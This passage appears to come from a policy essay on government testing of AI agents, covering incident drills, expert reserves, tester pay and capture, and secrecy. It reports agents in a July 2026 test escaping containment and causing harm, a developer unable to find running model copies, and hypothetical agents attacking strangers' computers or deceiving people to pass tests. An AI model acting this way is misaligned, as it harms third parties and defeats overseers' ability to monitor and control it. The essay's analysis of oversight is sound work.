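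Those exercises took place before agents had the capabilities they showed in July 2026. A more useful drill now would rehearse that summer's failures. Officials could send a test warning to each agency's published contact and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it. They could also ask a developer to find every running copy of a model, which OpenAI struggled to do in July. Neither exercise would require a developer to reveal how it trains its models.

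Governments could also recruit experts before they need them. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, proposed a civilian reserve of technologists who would work for the government at least 38 days a year. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's product chief, part-time officers. Their role is narrower, since they advise on military technology and do not respond to AI incidents.

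The Army's choice of people shows the main difficulty, which is conflict of interest. An OpenAI executive would have one when questioning OpenAI, and so would an executive from Meta, a competitor. An incident reserve would need academics, retired engineers and staff from several companies, so that officials could leave out anyone with a stake in the case. It would also help if members signed confidentiality agreements and passed security checks beforehand, so that they could see the kind of confidential data that BP's rivals rarely saw in 2010.

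### Pay, staff moves and secrecy

A public testing body needs far fewer people than an AI developer, which weakens the usual objection that governments can't afford good testers. The ordinary American civil service pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay senior researchers several times that. Fifty evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, which is double CAISI's budget but a tenth of the maximum value of the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic. The June order told officials to expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists, which helps recruitment but doesn't by itself raise pay.

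Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modeled on the one that American brokerage firms fund to police themselves. It could probably pay its staff more than a government agency could. But companies would have a significant say over reviews, so it might be easier for them to capture.

Testers may leave for the companies they test, or go easy on a future employer. But hiring people from those companies is useful, because it would be hard to learn how the companies work without them. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A waiting period before testers could join a company they had reviewed would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would make recruitment harder and wouldn't prevent cultural capture.

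Companies also worry that officials will leak their secrets. The June order allows for confidentiality terms and protection against insiders. AISI's July test raises a different concern, because every additional organization with an unfiltered model is another place from which an agent can cause harm. AISI accepts some of the blame. It was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and it had no system watching the test as it ran, so its security staff caught the problem through general monitoring. It is now adding such a system and tightening network controls. A government could also run its most dangerous tests on machines with no internet connection, although the results would be less realistic.

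### False reassurance

A government test might make people think a model is safer than it is. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of attacking a stranger's computer in each run. Testers who do 122 independent runs have about a 29 percent chance (0.99¹²²) of seeing no attack. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 per run, they would miss the behavior about 89 percent of the time, yet a million customer runs would produce around 1,000 attacks.

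Tests that check only results add to the problem. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check whether an agent had booked the right flight, but not how it did so. An agent that solved AISI's challenge by deceiving a stranger would pass that kind of test.

Testers can reduce the danger by publishing the number of runs, the test conditions, and what they left out. AISI did this in July, and GAO did much the same in November, though it withheld the prompts for safety reasons. Under the June framework, a company can say the government has reviewed its model even if outsiders don't know what the review covered.
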